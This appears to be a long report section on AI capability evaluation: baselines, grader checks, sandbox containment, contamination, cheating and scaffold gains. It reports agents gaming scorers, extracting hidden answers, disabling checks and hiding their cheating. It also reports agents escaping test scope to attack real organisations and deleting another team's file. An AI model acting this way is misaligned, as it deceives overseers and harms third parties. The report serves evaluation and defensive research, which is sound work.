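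A gold solver shows that someone who already knows the answer can pass, but not that the instructions are good enough for someone who doesn't. In SWE-bench Verified, the original programmers' repairs passed every test, including the tests that required a name the instructions didn't mention. To catch that kind of flaw, somebody new to the task has to try it with only the information the model will get.

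Human baselines can serve this purpose while also providing the times that METR needs for its time horizons, but they have their own biases. Suppose a fourth engineer had tried the 48-minute server repair and given up after three hours. METR averages only the successful times, so the task would still count as 48 minutes long. Including the fourth engineer's three hours would raise the figure to 66 minutes, which would still be too low because the engineer had not finished. Leaving out failures makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, which in turn makes the agents' time horizons look shorter.

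Payment also affects how hard people try. *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, by AISI staff members Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen, describes a 2024 scheme that paid people a base rate for each answer and a bonus for each correct one. When a question looked too hard, some people typed a short wrong answer and moved on. A baseline like that understates people's ability and makes the model look stronger by comparison. For large experiments, AISI now has colleagues look for ways to take the money without doing the work. It also agrees in advance with the officials who will use the results on which people to compare the model with, since experts with plenty of time and web access set a very different standard from novices in a hurry.

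More realistic tasks are harder to check. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that the institute moved from adapting public hacking puzzles to building its own cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of many machines, because the puzzles were too simple and rarely included defensive monitoring. A range has several operating systems, a realistic layout and defensive tools, any of which can be misconfigured. Ranges also don't stay difficult for long. On 2 December 2026, *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra models had beaten the hardest range the institute had built.

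### Checking a model that grades

When a language model grades long written answers, testers need to know how closely its grades match those of experts. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen measure the match with a statistic called Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here *D*ₒ is how much the graders disagree and *D*ₑ is how much they would disagree by chance. Alpha is 1 when they agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict. Simple percentages can mislead. If experts mark 90 of 100 answers as wrong and a grader marks all 100 as wrong, they agree 90% of the time, but alpha is about zero because the grader hasn't distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Alpha can also treat a near miss, such as "partly correct" instead of "correct", as a smaller error than a complete reversal. AISI typically saw values between 0.75 and 0.90 on its finished question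 sets.

A grader can have a high alpha and still be a little harsher on one model than on another, so for each system the institute also compares the share of answers the grader marks correct with the share the experts mark correct. A grader that worked well on weaker models may fail on stronger ones. When a new system is much more capable or comes from an unfamiliar family, experts typically grade 50 of its answers in each question set as a fresh check. This sample is fairly small, so if the grader agrees with the experts on 45 of the 50, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be from 79% to 96%.

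The institute's graders can also mark a response "no answer" when a model refuses or declines to try. Without that option, a model that knows how to do something dangerous but refuses to explain it would look the same as a model that doesn't know. With it, testers can report accuracy on the questions the model attempted as well as on all questions.

Inspect Evals recommends starting with 50 to 100 expert labels, and supplies a program that uses them to convert the judge's scores into estimates of what the experts would have given. It points out that ordinary error bars cover only the uncertainty from sampling questions, so a judge that is consistently too generous will produce a precise but wrong result. If the uncertainty is still too large after the correction, the testers need more labels.

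### The Inspect Evals checklist

Inspect Evals' *Evaluation Checklist* turns much of this into requirements for adding a test to the collection. Contributors must submit a validity report, which covers whether the test's name fits what it measures, whether the dataset is sound and whether the scoring is right. They must also submit a code quality review and an analysis of the transcripts for each model they ran. If there are more than 100 transcripts, a random sample of 100 is enough. A human maintainer reviews the code before accepting it.

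AI agents do much of the checking. According to the checklist, doing all of it by hand would be a lot of work. Inspect Evals' *AGENTS.md*, a file of instructions for those agents, describes automatic transcript scanners that flag failures caused by network trouble or missing software, correct answers in the wrong format, refusals, and successes by unintended means. For each scanner, the reviewer decides whether a flag should cancel a success, a failure or both. The file includes a caveat that automatic analysis may miss subtler problems.

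Contributors also run the test and publish the scores, preferably for three models from at least two companies, so that readers can compare them with the original paper's results. They run the whole dataset or $5 worth of computing per model, whichever costs less, with a minimum of 20 samples. With 20 samples, the standard error can be as large as 11 percentage points. A run this small can show that the software works and gives roughly the expected results, but a safety team would need a far larger one to decide whether a model had crossed a threshold.

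### Containing the agent

An experienced software engineer would recognise most of the work described so far. Web companies also rebuild machines from a fixed recipe, set time-outs and test their own tests, and machine-learning teams are used to checking labels and keeping some data back for the final measurement. But an AI agent, unlike ordinary software, might search for a way around its test, and safety testers often run agents with some safeguards off to see everything the model can do. They therefore have to protect the outside world from the agent.

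*Securing AI testing environments*, which the Australian government published in November 2026, defines a testing harness to include both the tools that evaluate an agent and the controls and monitoring that constrain it. It advises organisations to work out beforehand how an agent could misuse its tools and network access, to limit its permissions, to give it passwords that expire quickly, and to rehearse an emergency shutdown. It also cautions against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.

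AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cyber evaluation of seven models, with 122 runs on two ranges. In 10 of the runs, agents went beyond the test and acted against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Most came from one long chain of activity by a single agent, so they are poor evidence of how often such behaviour occurs. The most serious was an attempt to get harmful code into a public software project, which a human reviewer stopped. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

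None of the agents broke out of the sandbox. The testers had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, both common practices. The evaluation had no real-time monitoring of its own. General security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the activity began, and staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert.

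A misconfigured prompt also contributed to this behavior by leading the agent, in a number of runs, to treat the challenge as unsolvable within the intended scope. Such a bug would normally only make a score unreliable, but here it gave a persistent agent a reason to go outside that scope. The bug can't fully explain the behavior, because the agent did the same in some runs with correct instructions.

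The institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests. On 1 October, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that it had made three changes and could resume most of its evaluation work:

- It tightened internet access. Testers now have to justify giving an agent access to the internet, which used to be the default in these tests.
- It introduced monitoring that watches an evaluation as it runs and can flag or block actions outside its scope. In the pseudocode above, this check would come just before the line that runs the model's command.
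- It reassessed how it designs evaluations and their environments. The incident report had promised limits, set in advance, on what a misbehaving agent could reach, and extra checks that each task has a solution by the intended route.

Testers can also connect an agent to the internet by accident. OpenAI described a case at Irregular, an outside company that was testing its models. A fictional target had the same name as a real website, and a misconfiguration had left the test environment online. The model attacked the real site, apparently treating it as part of the exercise. Irregular paused the evaluations. Either checking the name or properly blocking network access would have prevented the attack.

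Tighter controls can make a model look weaker than it is. AISI had given agents internet access so that they could download tools, and because a human attacker would have the same access. Without it, an agent may fail because it lacks a common program, and a monitor that blocks a harmless command can end a promising attempt. The incident report doesn't estimate this effect. Testers could measure it by running harmless tasks with and without the restrictions, and could reduce it by putting copies of common tools inside the sandbox. Any remaining effect is part of the elicitation gap, and the safety margin has to cover it.

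Another option is to simulate everything. When the institute tested whether GPT-6 Astra would go beyond its remit, it used Petri, a tool in which language models simulate the computers and networks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that none of the model's actions could affect anything real. Simulation works well for finding out what a model will attempt, but it is much less useful for finding out what a model can do, because a language model decides whether each attack succeeds and may be wrong about how a real system would respond.

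## How do contamination and cheating distort a score?

A harness can work as its engineers intended and still produce a misleading score because of contamination or cheating. Contamination means that test questions or answers are in a model's training data or in anything it can look up, so the model may know the answers before the test starts or find them while it works. Cheating means raising a score by exploiting the test or breaking its rules, without solving the task as intended. For example, an agent may get the scorer to record a success without doing the task. The two overlap when an agent downloads a published solution that the rules forbid it to use.

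### How answers leak

Training data is the oldest source of contamination. Developers gather text from much of the public web, and a popular benchmark soon appears there in copies, forum threads and worked solutions. This text can raise a model's score even if the model hasn't memorized an answer word for word. If the training data included a discussion of the broken-server task, the model might check the certificate path first.

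Fine-tuning on similar tasks has a subtler effect. Suppose a developer trains a model on 500 website repairs, none identical to the test task but all involving a wrong path in a configuration file. The model does get better at that kind of repair. But the testers chose the task to represent server administration in general, and they can no longer infer much from a high score about how the model would handle a failed database.

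An agent with internet access can also find the answer during the attempt, even if the test is newer than the model. In late 2025, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched its old evaluation logs for such cases. It found some in Cybench, a set of 40 puzzles from past hacking competitions. The agent solves each puzzle by finding a secret string. Contestants had posted walkthroughs online, and GPT-5 found and used them to solve puzzles in three instances and o3 in one. CAISI found no such successes among the older or weaker models it checked, which suggests the problem grows as agents get better at searching.

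The test environment can contain the answer too. CAISI found that agents had read a Cybench solution in a configuration file they weren't meant to see. In SWE-bench Verified, the programming benchmark, some copies of the code came with a version history that included later fixes. The engineer who broke the server might likewise leave the original configuration file in a backup folder. A human administrator would also look for a backup, so whether restoring it counts as a leak depends on what the testers wanted to measure. CAISI also holds that a shortcut spoils the measurement if it violates the evaluator's intent, whether or not the model understood that it did.

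### The arithmetic of a leak

Let *c* be the share of test items whose answers the model has memorised, and *a* its true ability, meaning its success rate on items it has not seen. If it always passes the memorised items, its observed score *m* is

$$m = c + (1-c)a$$

With *c* = 0.2 and *a* = 0.4, the score is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.52. A company that had promised extra safeguards at 50% would have to apply them to a model whose real success rate was 40%.

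Suppose a fraction *c* of the test items has leaked and a model answers all of them correctly. If its true ability is *a*, the leak adds *c*(1 − *a*) to its score, so weak models gain the most. With 20% of items leaked, a model with a true ability of 0.4 would score 0.52, while one with a true ability of 0.9 would score 0.92. The leak would shrink the gap between them from 50 percentage points to 40.

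Testers who know *c* can work backwards:

$$a = \frac{m-c}{1-c}$$

Evaluators rarely know what share of the test items a model has memorised, because developers seldom publish their training data. An observed score of 52% implies a true ability of 47% if the model has memorised a tenth of the items, and 31% if it has memorised three tenths. These estimates also assume that the memorised items are no easier or harder than the rest. If the model could have solved all of them anyway, memorising them did not raise its score.

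### Defences against leaks

Evaluators can reduce contamination by writing new tasks and keeping them private. METR tries to develop tasks that have no solution on the public web, and recommends that developers also filter out training documents that might contain one. Tasks are hard to keep secret because every test sends them to whoever runs the model. When METR tests an open model on a hosting company's servers, it looks for a host that will keep no data. Outsiders also can't check private tasks for flaws like the ones OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified, and a model can still find a solution left in the sandbox.

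A canary string is a long random code that test authors put in every file of a public test, as in BIG-bench. Developers can search their training data for the string and remove any document that contains it. A model that can reproduce the string has probably been trained on the files. Filtering depends on the developer's cooperation, and it misses any copy, translation or forum post that omits the string, so a model that can't reproduce the string may still have been trained on the answers.

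Testers can check for memorisation by writing new questions of the same kind and difficulty as those in a public test, then comparing a model's scores on the two. The best-known example is GSM1k, which Scale AI wrote in 2024 to match GSM8k, a public set of school arithmetic problems. Some families of models scored several points lower on the new problems, while the strongest models at the time scored about equally well on both. Matching the two tests is difficult, and a slightly harder new test will make an uncontaminated model look contaminated. Small tests also make the comparison imprecise. If a model scores 52% on 100 public tasks and 40% on 100 new ones, the 95% margin of error on the 12-point difference is about 14 points, so chance could explain the difference. With 1,000 tasks in each set, the margin would be about 4 points, but few teams have the resources to write 1,000 long agent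 tasks.

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic have also made impossible versions of common benchmark tasks. An honest agent scores zero on these versions, so any success comes from cheating. CAISI reports that some leading models cheated in a majority of cases. The impossible versions measure how readily a model cheats, but not how much it has memorised.

Date cut-offs restrict a test to problems published after the model's training data ends. LiveCodeBench, for example, collects programming contest problems along with their release dates. Some of the problems become too old to use with each new model. The stated end date of a model's training data may not cover later rounds of training, and a cut-off is useless if the agent can search the web.

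Search filters address that last problem by blocking sites that host answers. CAISI reports that Scale AI found that blocking Hugging Face, which hosts many benchmarks, lowered models' performance by about 15%. But other sites also host answers, and an agent may be able to reach them without a search engine. On SWE-bench Verified, CAISI had allowed internet access so that agents could install the software each task required. In some attempts, o3 used that access to download a newer version of the program it was supposed to repair and read how somebody else had fixed it. Blocking all internet access would have prevented this, but it would also have stopped agents from installing the software they needed.

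When these defences fail, testers can exclude the contaminated tasks. METR first asks for specific evidence of memorisation, and does not accept an unusually high score as sufficient by itself. For example, the model might quote an existing solution at length, or score highly despite reasoning that shows little understanding of the task. If METR expects a task to take a lot of trial and error, a model that writes out a working solution straight away has probably seen it before.

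The earlier numbers illustrate this rule. Suppose an agent passes 52 of 100 tasks, and a tester suspects that it had memorised the answers to 20 of the tasks it passed. Excluding those 20 leaves 32 passes out of 80, or 40%. That is the better estimate if the tester is right, but if the tester is wrong, the exclusion has removed 20 genuine successes and lowered the agent's score from 52% to 40%.

### How agents cheat, and how testers notice

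Agents can also pass a test without knowing the answer. On SWE-bench Verified, o4-mini had to repair a program that stopped because an internal check failed. CAISI reports that the model disabled the check. In a cybersecurity test, GPT-4o was supposed to take a server offline by exploiting a particular flaw, but it sent the server data until it stopped responding. The attempt passed because the scorer checked only whether the server was down.

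CAISI found that successful cheating was rare on most of its benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, o4-mini passed 5 of 498 tasks by tailoring its code to the tests, which would add about one percentage point to its score. Attempts were far more common. Every model tried to guess the secret string on at least one Cybench task, but none succeeded. Some models edited the tests that would score their work, but this had no effect because the scorer restores the original tests before running them.

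AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model examined on AISI's own hacking tasks tried to cheat at least some of the time. Common methods were searching the internet for solutions, attacking systems other than the target, and probing the evaluation software for the answer. A news report by Constantin (2026), *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, gives rates of attempted cheating from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, over 475 runs per model. AISI found no clear relation between capability and cheating, whereas more capable models generally cheated more on the impossible benchmarks. This difference may be because an agent can only cheat or fail on an impossible task, and stronger agents are better at finding a cheat that works.

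Asking a model afterwards whether it cheated is an unreliable check. In AISI's experiments, models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it either. Claude Opus 4.7, which decides for itself how much reasoning to write, rarely wrote any about the cheating action. Written reasoning was more informative in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026), which tested 13 models on tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. In that study, 72% of the cheating episodes included an explicit rationale, but a monitor that relied on these rationales would have missed the other 28%.

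Testers therefore examine what the agent did. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three ways to detect cheating on programming problems that made it easy: extra tests hidden from the agent, a language model acting as judge, and a check for edits to the test files. The judge was highly effective in clear cases, and the hidden tests improved detection very little. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs, and several people review them before anyone changes a score.

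These methods find only some of the cheating. If a monitor flags 12% of runs and misses a fifth of all cheating runs, the true rate is 15%. AISI therefore treats its own rates as lower bounds. It also reviews transcripts by hand for every capability result it publishes and knows of no undetected cheating in them, but acknowledges the limits of this assurance. An agent may also hide its cheating. Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* describes a case documented by METR, in which an agent accidentally saw the correct answer to an estimation task and then widened its confidence interval so that its result would not look "implausibly tight".

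Preventing cheating often takes less effort than detecting it. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, simple changes that made the environment harder to exploit reduced cheating by 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7%, which implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%. The agents completed as many tasks as before. Telling agents not to cheat is less reliable, because they sometimes cite the instruction in their reasoning and then ignore it (MIRI, *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, 2026).

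Testers should also keep attempts separate. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents that could see their teammates' submissions. When the record of submissions was empty and the agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated. After seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% did. Rejecting the cheat was only a partial remedy, because 34% of agents still cheated after an AI reviewer rejected it. If six attempts at a task share a record, one early cheat could determine the outcome of all six, and the usual error bars, which assume independent attempts, would be far too narrow.

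### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

Cheating made an important capability measurement almost unusable in 2026. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its suite of software tasks to estimate the model's time horizon. OpenAI gave METR both the final model and a version without the usual guardrails, along with access to the model's raw reasoning.

METR counted a run as cheating if the model improved its performance by exploiting bugs in the environment or using strategies the task disallowed. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffold, a simple one called ReAct. It warned that the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording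 of the tasks can also affect how often a model cheats.

The estimate depended almost entirely on what METR did with the runs it had flagged:

| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | None published |

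The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. The middle interval extends to 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work. Two of the three figures exceed the suite's 16-hour limit, and METR does not regard any of them as a robust measurement.

Discarding the runs flagged as cheating assumes that the agent, without cheating, would have done as well on them as it did on the rest. If 100 runs on long tasks produce 30 honest successes, 30 honest failures and 40 cheats, counting the cheats as failures gives a success rate of 30%, counting them as successes gives 70%, and discarding them gives 50%. The agent might have done worse on the discarded runs, because agents have more reason to cheat when the honest route is hard. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions. The agent might also have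 done better, if it took shortcuts on tasks it could have solved. For GPT-5.6 Sol, discarding the cheats also left METR with no data on several long tasks, which are the tasks that show where a strong model begins to fail.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research, could not fully automate AI research, and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend in capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. This is weaker evidence than a direct measurement would have been, because extrapolating from a trend would miss a model that departs from it, and the scores came from the company being evaluated. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve METR's post, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions or tone.

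METR found the cheating partly reassuring. The model misbehaved openly and OpenAI reported incidents from its own monitoring, so METR thought more dangerous tendencies would probably have come to light too. It would worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* is more doubtful. It notes that Apollo Research, another outside tester, found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5 did.

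### Gray Swan's comparison of models

Newer OpenAI models cheat very little on at least one test. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that includes cheating rates for 20 models. The company keeps the test items private to keep them out of training data. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), each model faces 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repetitions of each variant. A model's cheating rate is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the scenarios.

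| Model | Developer | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

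The intervals are wide. Claude Opus 5.5's runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its rate may not differ from GPT-6.2 Sol's. But the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be noise. Rates also vary widely within a single company, as the three Google models show, which fits AISI's view that training methods strongly affect cheating.

Gray Swan measures behaviour on ordinary work. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was using. Gray Swan's rates can't be used to correct a capability score, because a model that cheats in 0.8% of ordinary tasks may cheat much more often on a hacking test that it finds nearly impossible. Testers still have to read the transcripts. METR's worry also applies, because testers can't tell from the figures alone whether a low rate comes from honest work or from cheating that the test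 failed to detect. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

### False alarms and hidden abilities

Leaderboards usually count cheating as failure, which keeps the ranking fair to models that followed the rules. Safety testers have to be more careful. If they count a cheat as a success, they risk a false alarm, but if they count it as a failure, they may miss an ability that the model has but did not need to use because a shortcut was available.

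Cheating may also be evidence of a dangerous skill. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their sandbox and attacked Hugging Face. Faisal recounts that about 1,200 of them had exchanged messages looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. Under the rules, such a run would score zero, even though breaking into a real company's systems is stronger evidence of hacking ability than solving most test puzzles. In an earlier case, one of AISI's hacking tasks was misconfigured and had no solution, and the agent ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. AISI says the agent could have succeeded if those systems had been less secure.

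How much a cheat reveals about an agent's abilities depends on whether the same move would work outside the test. An agent that copies a secret string from a walkthrough has shown that it can search the web, which is little help against a network nobody has written about. GPT-4o showed some ability to disrupt a weakly protected server when it sent a flood of data, but no ability to exploit the flaw in question. Extracting hidden source code, as GPT-5.6 Sol did, may take skills that would also be useful against a real target. In all these cases, testers can record a failure on the original task and still assess the cheat as evidence about a different ability.

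Leaving the decision to the testers could also let a developer that wants a low score dismiss inconvenient successes as flukes. METR's guidelines therefore allow testers to alter and rerun a task after a suspect success only if there is a clear bug in the agent or task code, or if new human attempts show the task is significantly easier than the original baseline suggested. They also treat a large fall in the score after testers remove or redo runs as evidence of gaming. Publishing the result under all three treatments, as METR did for GPT-5.6 Sol, lets readers see how much the score depends on the choice.

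If all three figures fall on the same side of a threshold, the choice of treatment doesn't affect the decision. If they don't, the most informative next step is to close the loophole and run the task again. An agent that then succeeds without exploiting a loophole had the ability all along. One that fails after several well-supported attempts probably relied on the shortcut, though its failure could also reflect poor elicitation. If the rerun uncovers a second loophole, the testers have to repeat the process.

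## How much do prompts, tools and scaffolds add?

An agent that fails a task after its testers have closed the loopholes might still succeed with clearer instructions, better tools or more time. The gain from these changes varies widely. Replacing one competent coding scaffold with another usually moves a current model's score by a few percentage points. But AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that giving the best models 20 times as many tokens raised their time horizon on cyber tasks from about two hours to about 14.

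### The techniques and why they work

The simplest technique is to put worked examples in the prompt, which researchers call few-shot prompting. For the broken server, the tester might include two short transcripts in which an agent repairs a mail server and a database. A language model tends to continue the pattern of the text it is given, so the examples show it how to format a command, how much to check and when to stop. Without them, a model that has only been pre-trained may not act as an agent at all. The examples must not come from the test itself. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, found that an agent supplied with τ-bench had real test items among its examples, and dropped that agent from their analysis.

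A model can also write out its reasoning before it answers, which is called chain of thought. The model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token, so a longer answer gives it more computation and lets it build on results it has already written down. For example, a model that has noted a missing certificate in the error log is more likely to check the path before it tries a repair. Testers once had to ask for this reasoning, but developers now train most models to do it, and testers choose an effort setting. The highest setting isn't always the best. When Kapoor and colleagues raised the effort of four models from 2025, accuracy stayed the same or fell in 21 of 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark.

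With tools, a model can look things up or calculate instead of guessing. An agent fixing a broken website can use a command line to see that the disk is full, and after the repair it can request the home page to check that the site works. On three benchmarks, Kapoor and colleagues found that agents that used tools to check their results were 13% to 87% more likely to succeed. Some of that difference may arise because easy tasks are also easier to check.

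Long tasks need context management, because a model often works less well as the conversation fills with old output. Scaffolds usually handle this with compaction, which replaces the early part of the conversation with a summary. A scaffold can also stop the agent and start a new one in the same workspace with the first agent's notes. Either method can lose important information. For example, if the summary omits an instruction to keep customer records, the agent may later delete them.

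Some scaffolds divide the work among several copies of the model. In Triframe, one of the two scaffolds that METR normally uses, one copy suggests a strategy before each action, several others propose actions, and another group rates the proposals. The scaffold carries out only the highest-rated one. A copy may notice mistakes more easily in a command it didn't write, and having a separate copy search through files keeps the output out of the main conversation. Dividing the work this way uses more tokens for each step.

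### Repeated attempts

Testers can spend extra tokens on one long attempt or on several separate ones. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds. To estimate it, testers run *n* attempts, count the *c* successes, and work out how often a random selection of *k* of those attempts would include a success:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

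The fraction is the share of selections that contain only failures. If an agent repairs the server in two of ten attempts, 56 of the 252 ways to choose five attempts contain no success. Pass@5 is therefore 1 − 56/252, or 0.78, compared with 0.20 for a single attempt.

Ten attempts give only a rough estimate. With one success instead of two, pass@5 would have been 0.50, and with three it would have been 0.92. Testers also have to calculate pass@k for each task before averaging, because agents with the same average success rate can have different pass@k scores. An agent that succeeds half the time on every task has a pass@5 of 0.97, while one that always solves half the tasks and never solves the others has a pass@5 of 0.50, because repeated attempts don't help it.

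Pass@k counts a success even if nobody could pick it out from the failures, but in practice someone has to choose an attempt to use. For questions with a short answer, the most common answer among the attempts is often a good choice. For longer work, testers can have a second model rate the attempts, although the result then depends on how well that model rates them.

A real attacker could use repeated attempts if failing has few consequences and success is easy to recognise. Someone looking for a flaw in a copy of a program on their own computer can run an agent a thousand times, and each run either demonstrates a flaw or doesn't. Against a live network, a failed attempt may alert the defenders, who may then change a password or block the route, making later attempts harder. Repetition also helps much less when the attacker can't tell a correct answer from a plausible wrong one. Similarly,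 in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) consider it most realistic for a test to tell an agent whether each answer is right when a program can verify the work, as with code and formal proofs, and less realistic for open-ended expert questions.

McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten short attempts that used the same total number of tokens. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, splitting the budget ten ways raised the success rate from 41.7% to 60.6%. On FrontierMath, whose problems need long calculations with tools, the rate rose only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and three of the newest models did worse with ten short attempts. An agent that gets a tenth of the tokens may run out before it makes any progress.

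### Gains measured in training compute

Percentage points on different benchmarks are hard to compare. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. Take a model that used an amount of computation *C* in training and reaches a certain score with the help of some technique. If a model without that technique would need *C′* to reach the same score, then

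$$\text{compute-equivalent gain} = \frac{C'}{C}$$

A gain of 5 means the technique raised the score as much as training with five times the compute would have. Most published figures are lower bounds. Toolformer, for instance, was a small model with access to a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat GPT-3 on questions about facts, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain from the tools was more than 20.

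| Technique | Gain | Measured on | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples | More than 26 | SuperGLUE, a set of language tests | 5 to 50 times higher |
| Step-by-step reasoning | More than 9 | Many benchmarks | 10 times higher |
| Tools (Toolformer) | More than 20 | Facts, mathematics and dates | Unchanged |
| An agent that plans and learns from its mistakes | More than 10 | HumanEval, a programming test | About 80 times higher |
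| A rater that picks the best of 100 solutions | More than 26 | A mathematics benchmark | 200 times higher |

The tools and the rater also required some fine-tuning, which took about 0.1% of the original training compute or less. Davidson and colleagues worry that these improvements need so little compute. They cite an estimate that the compute to train GPT-4 cost about $50 million, which very few organisations could afford, whereas almost any competent group can write a better prompt or scaffold. They therefore suggest a safety buffer.

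These figures are less informative about what a tester could add today. Davidson and colleagues took them from the papers that introduced each technique and ran no experiments of their own. Each figure applies to particular benchmarks, and worked examples helped less on others. Nobody knew how far the gains would add up if the techniques were combined. Most comparisons also started from models not trained in step-by-step reasoning or tool use, which current models learn before a tester sees them.

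In 2024, METR measured how much of an agent's ability came from the developer's post-training and how much testers could add. It used 195 fairly easy tasks, including server repairs like the example above, and allowed 500,000 tokens for each. Before post-training, GPT-4 succeeded 5% of the time with a worked example in the prompt and a very simple scaffold. By June 2023, OpenAI's post-training had raised this to 30% in the same scaffold. That gain was about as large as the gain from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold.

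METR then tried to improve on the 30%. It switched to OpenAI's chat format, added tools for browsing, editing files and structured reasoning, and trained a rater on 8,947 human judgements to choose the best of eight possible actions at every step. Together these changes brought the success rate to 38%, but with a margin of about 6 points on each figure, the gain was not statistically significant. Two popular open-source agents did noticeably worse than METR's simplest scaffold with the same model.

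METR took this as tentative evidence that once a developer has done competent post-training, there is no easy way to make the model dramatically more capable. The experiment may have overstated the effect of post-training. METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, and it had chosen some of the tasks because agents of about that level could do a few of them, which tends to exaggerate differences. On the other hand, METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's limited public service. The tasks were also not especially dangerous, and METR thought there might be more room for improvement on abilities OpenAI had not been trying to develop.

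### Comparisons from 2026

Tests on stronger models give very different answers depending on what the testers changed. In February 2026, METR tested whether Claude Code and Codex, the commercial coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, would beat its own general scaffolds. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) ran seven models in three coding scaffolds, which it calls harnesses. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared a plain loop with two scaffolds that plan first, on questions that require web searches and files. On two benchmarks, Kapoor and colleagues compared a general scaffold with one built for the benchmark. In another experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 had to find instructions that would make a second model write poems to a hidden judge's taste, learning from a limited number of the judge's ratings.

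| Comparison | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| METR | General scaffold to Claude Code or Codex | No significant change in time horizon |
| Liu and Han | One coding scaffold to another | Mostly within 5 points, with exceptions of up to 14 |
| Starace | Plain loop to a planning scaffold | Up to 28 points |
| Kapoor and colleagues | General scaffold to one built for the benchmark | Better in 20 of 24 comparisons |
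| Hidden-judge experiment | Encouraging prompt and fresh starts | Score roughly doubled |

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the quality of the starting scaffold. METR's scaffolds were already competent, which left commercial products little to improve. METR drew repeated random samples from its results to see how often each scaffold came out ahead. With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat METR's simple ReAct loop in 50.7% of the samples. With GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. The companies design these products to work with a human user, and GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering further help even though no user was present. METR thinks small changes to the prompts could bring moderate gains, and that a version of GPT-5 trained for Codex might do better, though probably not by more than a factor of two.

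Liu and Han also reran each scaffold unchanged, a check that most comparisons lack. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, switching scaffolds changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, the same as rerunning one scaffold. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 to 38 of the 45 tasks in every run, regardless of scaffold. With only 45 tasks, though, the comparison would fail to detect a real difference of about 12 percentage points roughly half the time.

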